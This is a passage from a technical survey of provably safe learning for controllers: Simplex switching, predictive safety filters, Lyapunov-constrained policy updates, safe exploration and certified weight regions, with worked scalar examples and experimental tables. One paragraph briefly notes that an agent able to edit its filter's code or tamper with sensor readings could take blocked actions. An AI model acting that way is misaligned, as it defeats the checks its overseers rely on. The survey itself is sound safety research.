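The *Simplex architecture* has a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a verified backup controller, and a module that switches between them. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a barrier certificate to verify the backup and derives the switching rule from the same certificate. Before each action, the module estimates the certificate's value one control period ahead and allows for the largest possible error in that estimate. If the action might take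 the system to a state from which the backup couldn't keep it safe, the backup takes over. The proof covers the backup and the switching rule, so the high-performance controller can be a neural network that retrains while the system runs.

Damare and colleagues tested this on a simulated microgrid (a small local power network) with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The solar panels' voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. In the simplest configuration, the neural controller reached the target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, while the backup took 102.3 milliseconds, so the neural controller was worth using when it was safe. The switching rule was not overly cautious. When a test controller kept raising the voltage, the rule switched to the backup about three control steps before a violation would have occurred.

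The next test was a search for small changes to the neural controller's inputs that would make it fail. From 100,000 starting states, the search found 8, 6 and 5 such cases in three configurations of the network. All 19 led to violations when the neural controller ran alone, but none did with the switching rule in place.

Whenever the backup took over, the system retrained the neural controller on its mistake. It returned control once a rough estimate indicated that the system would stay safe for at least $m$ steps, so a larger $m$ allowed more retraining. With $m = 3$ or $4$, the retrained controllers no longer failed in any of the 19 cases, but with $m = 2$ they still failed in some. Safety didn't depend on whether the retraining worked, because the switching rule stayed in place. The experiment doesn't show that the retrained controllers would resist new attacks, because the tests used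 the same cases that had triggered the retraining.

A *predictive safety filter* replaces the fixed backup controller with a plan that it recomputes at every step. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) begin with a small terminal set of states in which a known controller keeps the system safe forever. When the learner proposes an action, the filter searches for a sequence of $N$ actions that keeps the system within all limits and brings it into the terminal set, with the first action as close as possible to the proposal. The system carries out only that first action, then the filter plans again.

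This turns a plan of finite length into a guarantee that holds indefinitely. If the filter can't find a new plan at the next step, the remaining $N-1$ actions of the old plan still lead to the terminal set. If it keeps failing, the system follows the old plan to the end and switches to the terminal controller, which keeps it safe from then on. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) describes the more usual case, where the terminal set is invariant under its controller. The filter can then extend the old plan by one step, so a plan of full length always exists.

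In the scalar example, suppose the motor is limited to actions between $-0.3$ and $0.3$. In the terminal set $|x| \le 0.25$, the controller $u = -1.2x$ sends the state to zero in one step. At $x = 0.5$ the learner proposes $u = 0.3$, which would take the state to 0.9. From there, braking as hard as possible gives 0.78, 0.64, 0.46 and 0.26, and one more step reaches the terminal set. A filter that plans six steps ahead therefore accepts the proposal, while one that plans three steps ahead has to reduce it to about 0.03. A longer horizon gives the learner more freedom but takes longer to compute.

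For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits tighter at later steps of the plan, because prediction errors build up. If the errors are small enough and stay within their bound at all times with probability $p$, the system is safe at all times with probability at least $p$. Assuming that the bound holds at all times is a strong assumption in general, but it suits their setting, where the dynamics have no random noise and only some fixed parameters are unknown. One correct estimate of the range of those parameters covers every future step, so the risk doesn't build up over time as it does in the calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, where the model could be wrong anew at each step.

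In a simulated test, a pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With the filter, the policy learned to do this without any violations after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of experience. The same policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter also intervened less as the model improved.

Schoellig and colleagues compare the trade-offs of the main methods. Reachability analysis can approximate the largest possible safe set, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Barrier functions take less computation, but they usually certify a smaller set and are hard to construct for nonlinear systems. Predictive filters need only a small terminal set, but they must solve a planning problem at every step while the system runs.

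### What the guarantee costs and assumes

The most obvious objection is that the system may perform worse, as with the pendulum of Perkins and Barto. How much worse depends on how many harmless actions the filter blocks. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Their shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every experiment. But a coarser model is consistent with more environments, so its shield blocks more actions.

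All of these methods also need a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of shielding but argue that it is unavoidable when the set of safe actions depends on the state. Perkins and Barto needed both the dynamics and a suitable Lyapunov function in advance. Even a good model has some error. Damare and colleagues derived their certificate from a simplified model of the microgrid, and the voltages it predicted differed from those in the detailed simulation by up to 0.21%. That error is small compared with the 3% limit, but their theorem doesn't account for it.

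The usual reply is to allow only actions that are safe under every plausible model. If the growth factor in the scalar example could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, the admissible actions at $x = 0.5$ run from $-1.55$ to $0.35$, only slightly narrower than before. *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) proves a strong version of the any-policy theorem for systems with disturbances. Any Lipschitz continuous controller that meets its stricter barrier condition keeps the system forever in a smaller set inside the safe one. According to Schoellig and colleagues, reachability methods, barrier functions and predictive filters now all have versions for bounded and for random disturbances. None of them helps if the environment changes by more than the model allows. If the growth factor rose to 2.1, the action $0.35$ would take the state from 0.5 to 1.4.

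A filter can also hide that a policy has become unsafe. Suppose the learner in the scalar example ends up proposing $u = 5$ in every state. A filter with $\lambda = 0$ reduces this to $1 - 1.2x$, so the system moves to $x = 1$ and stays there, apparently safe. If the filter then fails for a single step, the state jumps to 6.2.

Training can encourage a policy to rely on its shield. When the shield replaces an action, the learner can either be penalised for its original choice or receive the reward for the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if it receives the reward, unsafe choices may well be part of an optimal policy, because they never have bad consequences. Penalties discourage unsafe choices but may not eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training. Damare and colleagues penalise the neural controller heavily whenever it triggers the backup. Engineers can also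 monitor how often a filter intervenes, but they can't learn from this about states the system hasn't visited yet, which is one reason to certify the policy's own weights as well.

Finally, the theorem assumes that every action passes through the filter and that learning never changes the filter. This is easy to arrange when the learner's only output is a torque or a voltage, and Alshiekh and colleagues list the clear boundary between learner and shield as an advantage of their method. An agent that can edit files on the computer running its filter, or tamper with the sensor readings the filter uses, could take actions the filter is meant to block. To cover such an agent, the model would have to include the filter's code in the state and treat every edit as an action to be checked for admissibility.

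## How do Lyapunov-constrained learning algorithms keep each update safe?

Lyapunov-constrained algorithms restrict the policy itself, whereas a safety filter has to stay on after training because the policy behind it may be unsafe. The algorithms use the current policy's certificate to identify new policies that would also be safe, choose the best one, and compute a new certificate for the next update. This works perfectly in one classic control problem. When the dynamics are unknown or the policy is a neural network, the theorems need assumptions that practical versions of the algorithms often don't meet.

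### Policy iteration

The classic problem is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, which has linear dynamics and a cost that is quadratic in the state and the action. Kleinman published an algorithm for the continuous-time problem in 1968, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits the discrete-time algorithm to Hewer in 1971. Both use *policy iteration*, which alternates between policy evaluation and policy improvement. Policy evaluation computes $V(x)$, the total future cost of running the current policy forever from state $x$. Policy improvement then chooses, in each state, the action that minimises the cost of the next step plus the old $V$ at the resulting state.

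In the scalar example $x^+ = 1.2x + u$, let each step cost $x^2 + u^2$. A stable policy $u = -kx$ then has total cost $V(x) = Px^2$, and the two steps are

$$P = \frac{1 + k^2}{1 - (1.2 - k)^2}, \qquad k_{\text{new}} = \frac{1.2\,P}{1 + P}.$$

A gain of $k = 1$ gives $P = 2.083$. The next gain is 0.811, with $P = 1.953$, and the one after that is 0.794, which is within 0.0002 of the best possible gain.

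Every policy in this sequence is stable, and the proof takes only a few lines. During policy improvement, the old policy's action is always one of the options, and its immediate cost plus the later cost is exactly $V_{\text{old}}(x)$. The new action can't do worse, so under the new policy

$$x^2 + u^2 + V_{\text{old}}(x^+) \le V_{\text{old}}(x).$$

The old cost function therefore falls by at least $x^2$ at every step, which makes it a Lyapunov function for the new policy. With $k = 0.811$, for example, it falls from $2.083x^2$ to $0.316x^2$ in one step.

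Adding up the same inequality over all future steps shows that the new policy's total cost from $x$ is at most $V_{\text{old}}(x)$. So $V_{\text{new}}(x) \le V_{\text{old}}(x)$ in every state, the handover condition always holds, and the system can switch policies at any moment. Each certificate is also at least $x^2$, the cost of the current state, so $x_t^2 \le V_0(x_0) = 2.083\,x_0^2$ at all times, however many updates there are. A system that starts within 0.69 of the target never leaves the safe set $|x| \le 1$. The scalar state shrinks at every step anyway, but the argument also works with several state variables, where switching between stable policies can otherwise cause divergence.

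*Convergence and Robustness of Value and Policy Iteration* (Song, Wu and Iannelli, 2024) compares policy iteration with value iteration, which updates the cost function directly and never fully evaluates a policy. Both methods converge to the optimum, but value iteration can start from $P = 0$, which corresponds to the unstable policy $u = 0$, so running each intermediate policy on the system would be unsafe.

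In practice, policy evaluation is never exact. *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2020) lists sources of error including noise, inaccurate estimates of the dynamics and stopping a numerical solver early. Song and colleagues prove that both kinds of iteration tolerate sufficiently small errors in the model. In the scalar example, the model can be far off, since the optimal policy for any growth factor between 0.4 and 2.5 still stabilises the true system, whose growth factor is 1.2.

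*Invariantly Admissible Policy Iteration for a Class of Nonlinear Optimal Control Problems* (2014) extends the method to a class of nonlinear systems. It proves that the old cost function is still a Lyapunov function for the new policy, but only inside one of that function's level sets. *Data-Driven Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) shows how to compute Kleinman's exact sequence from measured data, without a model of the dynamics, though the learner still needs a stable policy to start from.

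Many learning algorithms instead use *policy gradient* methods, which change the policy's parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the cost. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that these also reach the optimum, even though the problem isn't convex. The cost discourages unstable policies because it rises to infinity as a policy approaches instability, but a long step can jump past that rise. From $k = 0.25$, where $P$ is 10.9, a gradient step with step size 0.001 moves to $k = 0.46$ and lowers $P$ to 2.7. With step size 0.01 it lands on $k = 2.32$, where the closed loop is unstable. Policy gradient also lowers only the average cost over the starting states. With several state variables, the new policy's cost may be higher than the old one's in some states, so the handover condition no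 longer holds automatically.

### A budget for expected harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* allows for random outcomes and separates safety from performance. In each state the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and known or unknown probabilities determine the next state. One cost, $c(x,a)$, measures performance, such as fuel use. Another, $d(x)$, measures harm, such as 1 for every step that a vehicle spends on an obstacle. A policy is safe if its expected total harm in an episode that starts at $x_0$ stays within a budget $d_0$:

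$$D_\pi(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d(x_t)\Big] \le d_0,$$

where $T$ is the step at which the episode ends.

The usual way to solve such problems is the *Lagrangian method*, which adds a penalty for harm to the ordinary cost and adjusts its weight during training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that this only produces a safe policy at the end of training and guarantees little about the policies along the way. Their method starts from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that is already within the budget. It builds a non-negative function $L$ that is zero when the episode ends, has $L(x_0) \le d_0$, and satisfies

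$$d(x) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L(x^+)] \le L(x) \quad \text{for every state } x$$

when $\pi = \pi_B$. We can think of $L(x)$ as an allowance for all the harm still to come from $x$.

The safety theorem guarantees that any other policy that satisfies the same inequality is safe. At each step, the expected harm is no larger than the expected drop in $L$. $L$ starts at no more than $d_0$ and never falls below zero, so the expected total harm is at most $d_0$. The learner can therefore choose whichever of these policies performs best.

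The simplest choice for $L$ is the baseline's expected future harm, except that harm alone would leave the learner little freedom. Chow and colleagues therefore add a small amount $\epsilon$ to the harm at every step and set it so that $L$ uses up the whole budget:

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(d(x_t) + \epsilon\big) \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\Big], \qquad \epsilon = \frac{d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[T]}.$$

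With this function, the inequality for the new policy becomes

$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a|x) - \pi_B(a|x)\big)\, Q_L(x,a) \le \epsilon,$$

where $Q_L(x,a) = d(x) + \epsilon + \mathbb{E}[L(x^+) \mid x, a]$. This constraint is linear in the action probabilities $\pi(a|x)$, so the learner can find the best permitted policy by solving one small linear program per state.

For example, suppose the baseline hits 2 obstacles per trip on average, the budget is 5, and a trip takes 30 steps on average. The spare budget is 3, so $\epsilon = 3/30 = 0.1$. In some state the baseline always takes a detour, and $Q_L$ is 0.4 higher for a shortcut. The new policy may take the shortcut with probability at most 25%, because $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$.

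In the next round the new policy becomes the baseline, and the algorithm computes a new $L$. Chow and colleagues prove that each policy in the sequence stays within the budget and performs at least as well as the one before. Their guarantee that the permitted set contains an optimal policy holds only if the baseline is already close to an optimal policy. Otherwise, the sequence may settle on a worse policy.

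The first tests used a 25-by-25 grid where a vehicle had to reach its destination while staying within a budget of 5 for obstacles. With a known model, the Lyapunov-based version of policy iteration kept to the budget at every obstacle density and performed well. Older methods with stricter constraints were also safe but barely improved on the baseline, while the Lagrangian methods began to break the budget as the obstacles became denser. In a second set of tests, neural networks learned without a model, starting from a random policy. Once the Lyapunov-based versions had found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe too.

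Whether this is a certificate of the earlier kind depends on how we define harm. If $d$ is 1 when the system fails and the episode ends there, $D_\pi(x_0)$ is the probability of failure and $L$ meets the conditions of a supermartingale certificate. For other definitions, a bound on expected harm is much weaker than an invariant set. For example, an episode in the grid world lasts at most 200 steps, so a policy could spend every step on an obstacle in 2.5% of episodes and still meet a budget of 5, if it avoided all obstacles in the rest.

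The budget also resets each episode, so over 1,000 episodes the guarantee allows an average of 5,000 steps on obstacles in total. Even under the stricter definition, the risk bounds add up across episodes. Because every new policy starts at $x_0$, the algorithm never has to compare two certificates during an episode. A system that changed its policy during an episode would need the handover condition again, with $L$ as the certificate.

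### Neural networks and the gap between theorem and practice

The theorem requires the inequality to hold in every state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) offers two approximations. *Parameter projection* adjusts the network's weights until they satisfy a linear approximation of the constraint, averaged over a sample of states. A policy can therefore exceed its allowance in some states if it stays well below it in others. *Action projection* adds a safety filter as the network's final layer, which applies the linearised constraint in the current state. Both methods rely on a second neural network, a *critic*, to estimate future harm.

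In simulated tasks, such as running under a speed limit or collecting objects while avoiding bombs, both versions quickly brought the harm below the limit, while the Lagrangian method kept oscillating around it. In a navigation task, where a robot had to reach a goal while keeping its total collision energy below a limit, all the algorithms settled above that limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the neural networks, randomness in the task and a limit that was too strict. They also ran the policy with action projection on a real robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office and avoided furniture and people.

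Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, replace the projection with a logarithmic barrier. Let $\Delta Q$ be the amount by which the new policy's action raises the critic's estimate of future harm in a given state, compared with the current policy's action. The algorithm adds this penalty to the learning objective:

$$-\beta \log(\epsilon - \Delta Q)$$

The penalty grows without limit as $\Delta Q$ approaches the allowance $\epsilon$, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the learner is. But in practice the algorithm uses only the penalty's slope at the current policy, where $\Delta Q = 0$, and that slope is the same as for an ordinary penalty on harm with weight $\beta/\epsilon$. The learner therefore becomes more cautious as the allowance shrinks, but nothing strictly prevents an unsafe update.

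They compared the methods on 12 simulated robot tasks and counted how many of the policies each method ran during training were unsafe. One of the methods was *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), from 2017, which limits each update to a small change and uses a linear approximation of the constraint. They wrote their own implementation of the action projection method because the original code wasn't available. The table gives the share of unsafe policies for five of the tasks. Its last column compares the barrier method's final reward with that of a learner without a constraint.

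| Task | CPO | Action projection | Backtracking only | Barrier | Barrier's relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 79% | 78% | 85% | 4% | 48% |
| PointGoal2 | 75% | 98% | 94% | 34% | 3% |
| CarGoal1 | 89% | 54% | 79% | 3% | 38% |
| CarPush1 | 10% | 26% | 23% | 1% | 49% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 1% |

The barrier method had at most 4% unsafe policies in every task except PointGoal2, where even a learner trained only to avoid harm did not become safe. In the four tasks with a four-legged robot, such as DoggoGoal1, the barrier method had no unsafe policies, but it earned at most about 1% of the unconstrained learner's reward, so it achieved safety without learning to do the tasks.

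"Backtracking only" is a deliberately crude method. Its updates don't account for safety while the current policy is safe. If the policy becomes unsafe, the method trains it only to reduce harm until it is safe again. CPO and action projection use the same recovery rule as a backup. The crude method did about as well overall as both of them, which suggests that the other two stayed near the limit mostly by repairing unsafe policies, and that their constraints did little to prevent such policies. This matters for any claim of safety during training, because the recovery rule takes effect only after the system has run an unsafe policy.

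*ProSh* (2025) notes that the guarantees of Chow and colleagues depend on accurate critics, linear approximations that hold near the current policy, and a well-behaved backup policy. Its own method restricts the agent's actions and gives a bound on harm during training that depends only on the error of the backup policy's critic. This requires fewer assumptions, but someone still has to bound that error. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) combines the two main ideas. It only penalises violations of the decrease condition during training, then corrects each action after training with a projection similar to the one from 2019.

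With several agents, one agent's update can also undo another's. *TRIDENT* (2026) therefore updates its agents one at a time. Each agent solves its own constrained problem, given the new policies of the agents already updated and the old policies of the rest.

### Learning the dynamics and enlarging the safe region

An algorithm that learns a model of the dynamics can provide a stronger guarantee than a bound on expected harm. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) certify a *region of attraction*, which is an invariant set from which the system also converges to its target. They consider systems with partly unknown dynamics and no random disturbances.

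Their model is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts the next state and also gives a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and larger further away. Under certain smoothness assumptions, there is a number $\beta$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state is always within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction $\mu$. This holds for all states, actions and updates at once, so the risk doesn't build up as the policy changes. The algorithm accepts an action $u$ in state $x$ if the Lyapunov function falls even in the worst case:

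$$V(\mu(x,u)) + L_V\, \beta\, \sigma(x,u) < V(x)$$

Here $L_V$ bounds how quickly $V$ can change between states. If the policy's action passes this test at every state in a level set of $V$, that level set is a region of attraction.

In the scalar example with $k = 1$ and $V = x^2$, the predicted next state from $x = 0.5$ is 0.1. If the error is at most 0.2, the true next state is at most 0.3 and $V$ falls. From $x = 0.9$, the prediction is 0.18. If the learner has no data from that area and the error could be as large as 0.8, the next state might be 0.98, so the certified region must exclude 0.9. Once new measurements reduce the possible error to 0.5, the worst case is 0.68 and the region can expand.

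To collect those measurements, the learner may try actions that its policy would not choose, as long as the worst possible next state is still inside the certified region, from which the current policy can bring the system back. The learner picks the permitted action whose outcome is most uncertain, updates the model, improves the policy and recomputes the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no experiment takes the system outside the true region of attraction. They also prove that after finitely many measurements the learner has explored at least as much as an ideal learner that knows the dynamics inside the safe region up to a small error.

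A computer can't check every state, so the algorithm checks a grid and requires $V$ to fall by an extra margin that accounts for the states between grid points. In the scalar example, that margin is 6.8 times the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. With 100 grid points between $-1$ and $1$, the test fails for $|x|$ below about 0.27 even if the model is perfect, because $V$ is too small there to fall by the margin. This is one reason the method needs an initial policy that is known to be stable near the target. The grid also becomes unmanageable with more state variables, since 100 points for each of six variables make $10^{12}$ points.

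In the experiment, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay within the true one, and the pendulum never fell. But the theoretical value of $\beta$ was too cautious for efficient learning, so the experiment used 2 instead. With that value, the decrease condition is likely to hold in each state individually, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee for all states together. The results therefore support the method, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to this experiment.

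### Progress since 2025

Berkenkamp and colleagues left open the general question of how large the safe region reached by exploration can be. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) answers it for systems without random disturbances. The paper's model assigns a set of possible next states to each state and action. A *feasible zone* is a control invariant set of safe states, together with the actions that keep the system in that set whichever possible next state occurs.

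The method alternates between computing the largest feasible zone for the current model and using data from that zone to rule out possible next states elsewhere. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. When both stop changing, exploration has reached its limit. In a test with 1,271 combinations of position and velocity, the learner started with a model that was exact only near the target. After eight rounds, it had found the entire largest possible zone without any violations.

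To draw conclusions about states it hasn't visited, the learner needs a bound on how much the next state can change when the current state or action changes. The true value in this test was 1.73. With a bound of 1.90, the learner still found the whole zone. With a bound of 2.00, which is 16% too high, the system stayed safe but the learner found only 1.08% of the zone, and with 2.50 it found only 0.84%. An underestimate would be worse, because the learner could rule out transitions that really happen. Yang and colleagues note that engineers usually can't compute the true value accurately, so they choose a large bound to be safe.

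Another problem is that the learner may be unable to prove any action safe. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) lets the controller break the decrease condition when it has to, with a penalty in its objective, so the condition doesn't guarantee safety at those steps. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), when no action is provably safe, the learner tries one that would be safe under an optimistic estimate and uses the result to improve its model. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a provably safe action always becomes available before the system reaches the edge of the safe set.

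The most practical of the recent methods returns to a budget for expected harm. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) criticise the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues for needing a grid and a manual reset after every step. Their own method starts with a cautious policy that meets the budget under every plausible model, for example one trained in a simulator. During each episode, the learner follows its new policy and tracks the harm so far. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. With a budget of 5 and 3 units already used, the learner could take an action with an estimate of 1.5 but not one with 2.5.

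With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected harm provably stays within the budget in every episode. The total reward lost compared with the best safe policy also provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. In earlier work with similar guarantees, the policies could perform arbitrarily badly during exploration.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal, with 60 control decisions per second. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety budget throughout training and finished with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. The practical version estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, so the theorem applies only as far as those estimates are reliable. The team names two open problems in the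 theory: bounding the probability of reaching particular states, and learning from a single continuous run without resets.

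## Can a whole region of network weights be certified before learning starts?

In the scalar example, every gain $k$ from 0.2 to 2.2 keeps the safe set $|x| \le 1$ invariant. Once a developer has proved this, any algorithm can change $k$ without a new proof, as long as the software moves values outside that range to the nearest endpoint. For example, a proposed gain of 0.1 becomes 0.2.

For a neural network with weights $\theta$, the equivalent is a region $T$ of weight vectors that satisfies

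$$B(f(x,\pi_\theta(x))) \le \lambda B(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in T \text{ and every } x \text{ with } B(x) \le 0.$$

All policies in $T$ then share one certificate, so the learner can update at any moment and in any order. The policy is also safe without a run-time filter, which might fail. The hard part is proving a property of infinitely many networks at once. So far, researchers have mostly done this for properties easier to check than the one above.

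### Repairing certificates after retraining

An early method repaired certificates instead of defining a region in advance. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) attaches a certificate to each verified property of a network. ("Regression" here means an update that breaks something that used to work, as in software.) The certificate gives a range for every neuron's output. The ranges in each layer imply those in the next, and the ranges in the last layer imply the property.

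Retraining then includes a penalty for leaving these ranges, plus a few artificial examples drawn from the inputs the certificate covers. If a certificate no longer holds, the algorithm tries to verify the property from scratch. If that fails, it adjusts individual neurons until the ranges hold.

Ordinary retraining broke the verified property in 5 of 42 networks for aircraft collision avoidance and all 50 robustness properties of two image classifiers. Pham and Sun's method preserved all of them. Its repairs can reduce accuracy, and in one collision-avoidance network accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. If a repair fails, the algorithm drops the certificate, so a developer doesn't know before training whether a property will survive.

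### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling do give a guarantee before training. They define a *locally invariant domain* as a connected region $T$ of weight vectors that contains the current weights and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(\theta', x, y)] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\phi$ is a score where lower is better, such as the error rate. "Invariant" means that the requirement holds throughout the region, not that a system stays in a set of states over time.

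After each training step, the software projects the new weights onto the nearest point in the certified region $T$. The guarantee then holds for any training algorithm and any new data, even data an adversary chose. A region containing only the current weights would satisfy the definition but allow no learning, so the aim is to find a large region.

To make the problem manageable, the method considers only boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. *Interval bound propagation* then bounds the outputs of the networks in the box. For example, if a neuron receives the inputs 1 and 2, and its weights lie in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $[-0.6, -0.4]$, its output must be between $-0.3$ and $0.3$. Passing such ranges from layer to layer gives a range for the score of each possible label. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, every network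 in the box classifies that input correctly. This check takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

The search for a large box maximises

$$\text{size}(T) + \nu\,\big(\delta - \text{worst-case error in } T\big),$$

where $\nu \ge 0$ is the weight on the safety requirement. A *primal-dual* algorithm alternates between two steps. One moves the edges of the box to increase the expression, and the other raises $\nu$ if the worst-case error exceeds $\delta$ and lowers it otherwise. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses a smooth substitute. The final box may also slightly violate the requirement, so a separate check computes its true worst-case accuracy.

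The largest box is often not the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling found that the search kept widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output while leaving the decisive weights almost fixed. Their program therefore saves several boxes during the search, certifies each one, and lets the learner use whichever best suits the new task.

The definition refers to an average over all possible inputs, but the check only uses $N$ samples. For scores between 0 and 1, the measured worst-case error $\hat\phi$ must therefore meet a stricter limit:

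$$\hat\phi \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

The guarantee then holds with probability at least $1-\beta$. With 1,000 samples and 99% confidence, the correction is 4.8 percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires 94.8% accuracy on the samples. With 10,000 samples, the correction is 1.5 points. The bound covers every network in the box only if the box was chosen without using these samples.

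If the network learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own region and the weights must stay in the intersection. In the scalar example, a second environment with a growth factor of 2.1 requires a gain between 1.1 and 3.1. A controller that must be safe in both environments can use gains from 1.1 to 2.2. Adding a third environment with a growth factor of 3.5 would leave no safe gain, because it requires a gain of at least 2.5. Adding tasks can never enlarge the intersection, but a developer who has kept some of the old data can compute a new region around the current weights that meets all the old requirements.

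Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling tested the method on a network that learned handwritten digits in five pairs. When the network had to tell all the digits apart, its accuracy was competitive with methods that give no guarantee. But a box can be very restrictive. In a two-task version, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second task inside an ordinary box. Accuracy rose to 73% when the search could use some data from that task in advance to decide which 82.5% of the weights to freeze. Without such data, the best result was 39%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 20 percentage points.

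In the tests with photographs and language models, the boxes covered only a small classifier at the end. For hate-speech detection, for instance, a fixed language model turned each text into a list of numbers, and only the layer that classified those numbers could change. The certificate therefore doesn't cover changes to the language model.

A bound on average error is also too weak to certify most controllers. A policy that chooses a safe action in 99% of situations may crash in the remaining 1%, and two policies in the same region of weights may fail in different situations.

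### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the average with a requirement that must hold in every relevant state. The method adapts a policy that is safe on one task to another task while keeping it safe on the first. It applies to systems with finitely many states and actions and has three steps.

1. An engineer provides a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. The program lists every *safety-critical* state, meaning one with at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions.
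2. The program searches for a large box around the current weights in which every policy prefers a safe action in every listed state.
3. The policy learns the new task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient algorithm. After each gradient step, the program moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest limit.

The second step needs a condition that interval bounds can check. If a state has $m$ safe actions, the policy must give them a total probability above $m/(m+1)$. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, for example, the total must exceed 75%. The most likely safe action then has a probability above 25% and the unsafe action has less, so a policy that always takes its most likely action will take a safe one. The program finds the largest $m$ among the listed states and applies its threshold to all of them. This is stricter than necessary, and some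 safe policies fail it.

Anisimov and colleagues compared this with unconstrained PPO and with *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task but sets no hard limit on those changes. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, which move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. The table gives averages over ten repetitions. The first two result columns are for the old task, after the policy has learned the new one.

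| Environment | Method | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe runs | Reward on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | Unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | Unconstrained | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | Unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
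| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

In Poisoned Apple, the two other methods made unsafe choices only in states that their test runs never reached, so the test runs alone would not have revealed the problem. SafeAdapt preserves safety but not performance on earlier tasks. Its reward on the old Poisoned Apple task fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

Anisimov and colleagues assume that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action. Every policy in the box takes such an action, so the set of all safe states is invariant, even if the policy changes in the middle of a run. Without this assumption, a policy could reach a state where every action is unsafe, because the labels account for only the next step.

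The assumption is reasonable in a grid where the agent can turn back at any time, but it fails in many physical systems. For example, if the scalar system's motor is limited to actions between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, no policy that starts at $x = 0.6$ can keep the system safe. The one-step rule still labels every action at $x = 0.6$ safe, because none takes the next state beyond 0.82. This system violates the assumption because no action is safe when the state is between 0.917 and 1.

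An engineer could fix this by labelling every state with $|x| > 0.5$ as unsafe, but would first have to compute the largest control invariant set. That requires a model of the dynamics, which SafeAdapt otherwise doesn't need. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, which would encode the same information.

The guarantee also covers only the old task. While the agent learns the new one, it may fall into holes that the labels don't include. The guarantee doesn't cover random exploration either, since the proof applies only to a policy that always takes its most likely action. In Frozen Lake, the network's input includes a marker for the current task, so the certified inputs never occur in the new task. This makes it easier to learn new behaviour without changing the old. Poisoned Apple has no such marker, so it is a harder test in that respect.

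### The ball verifier

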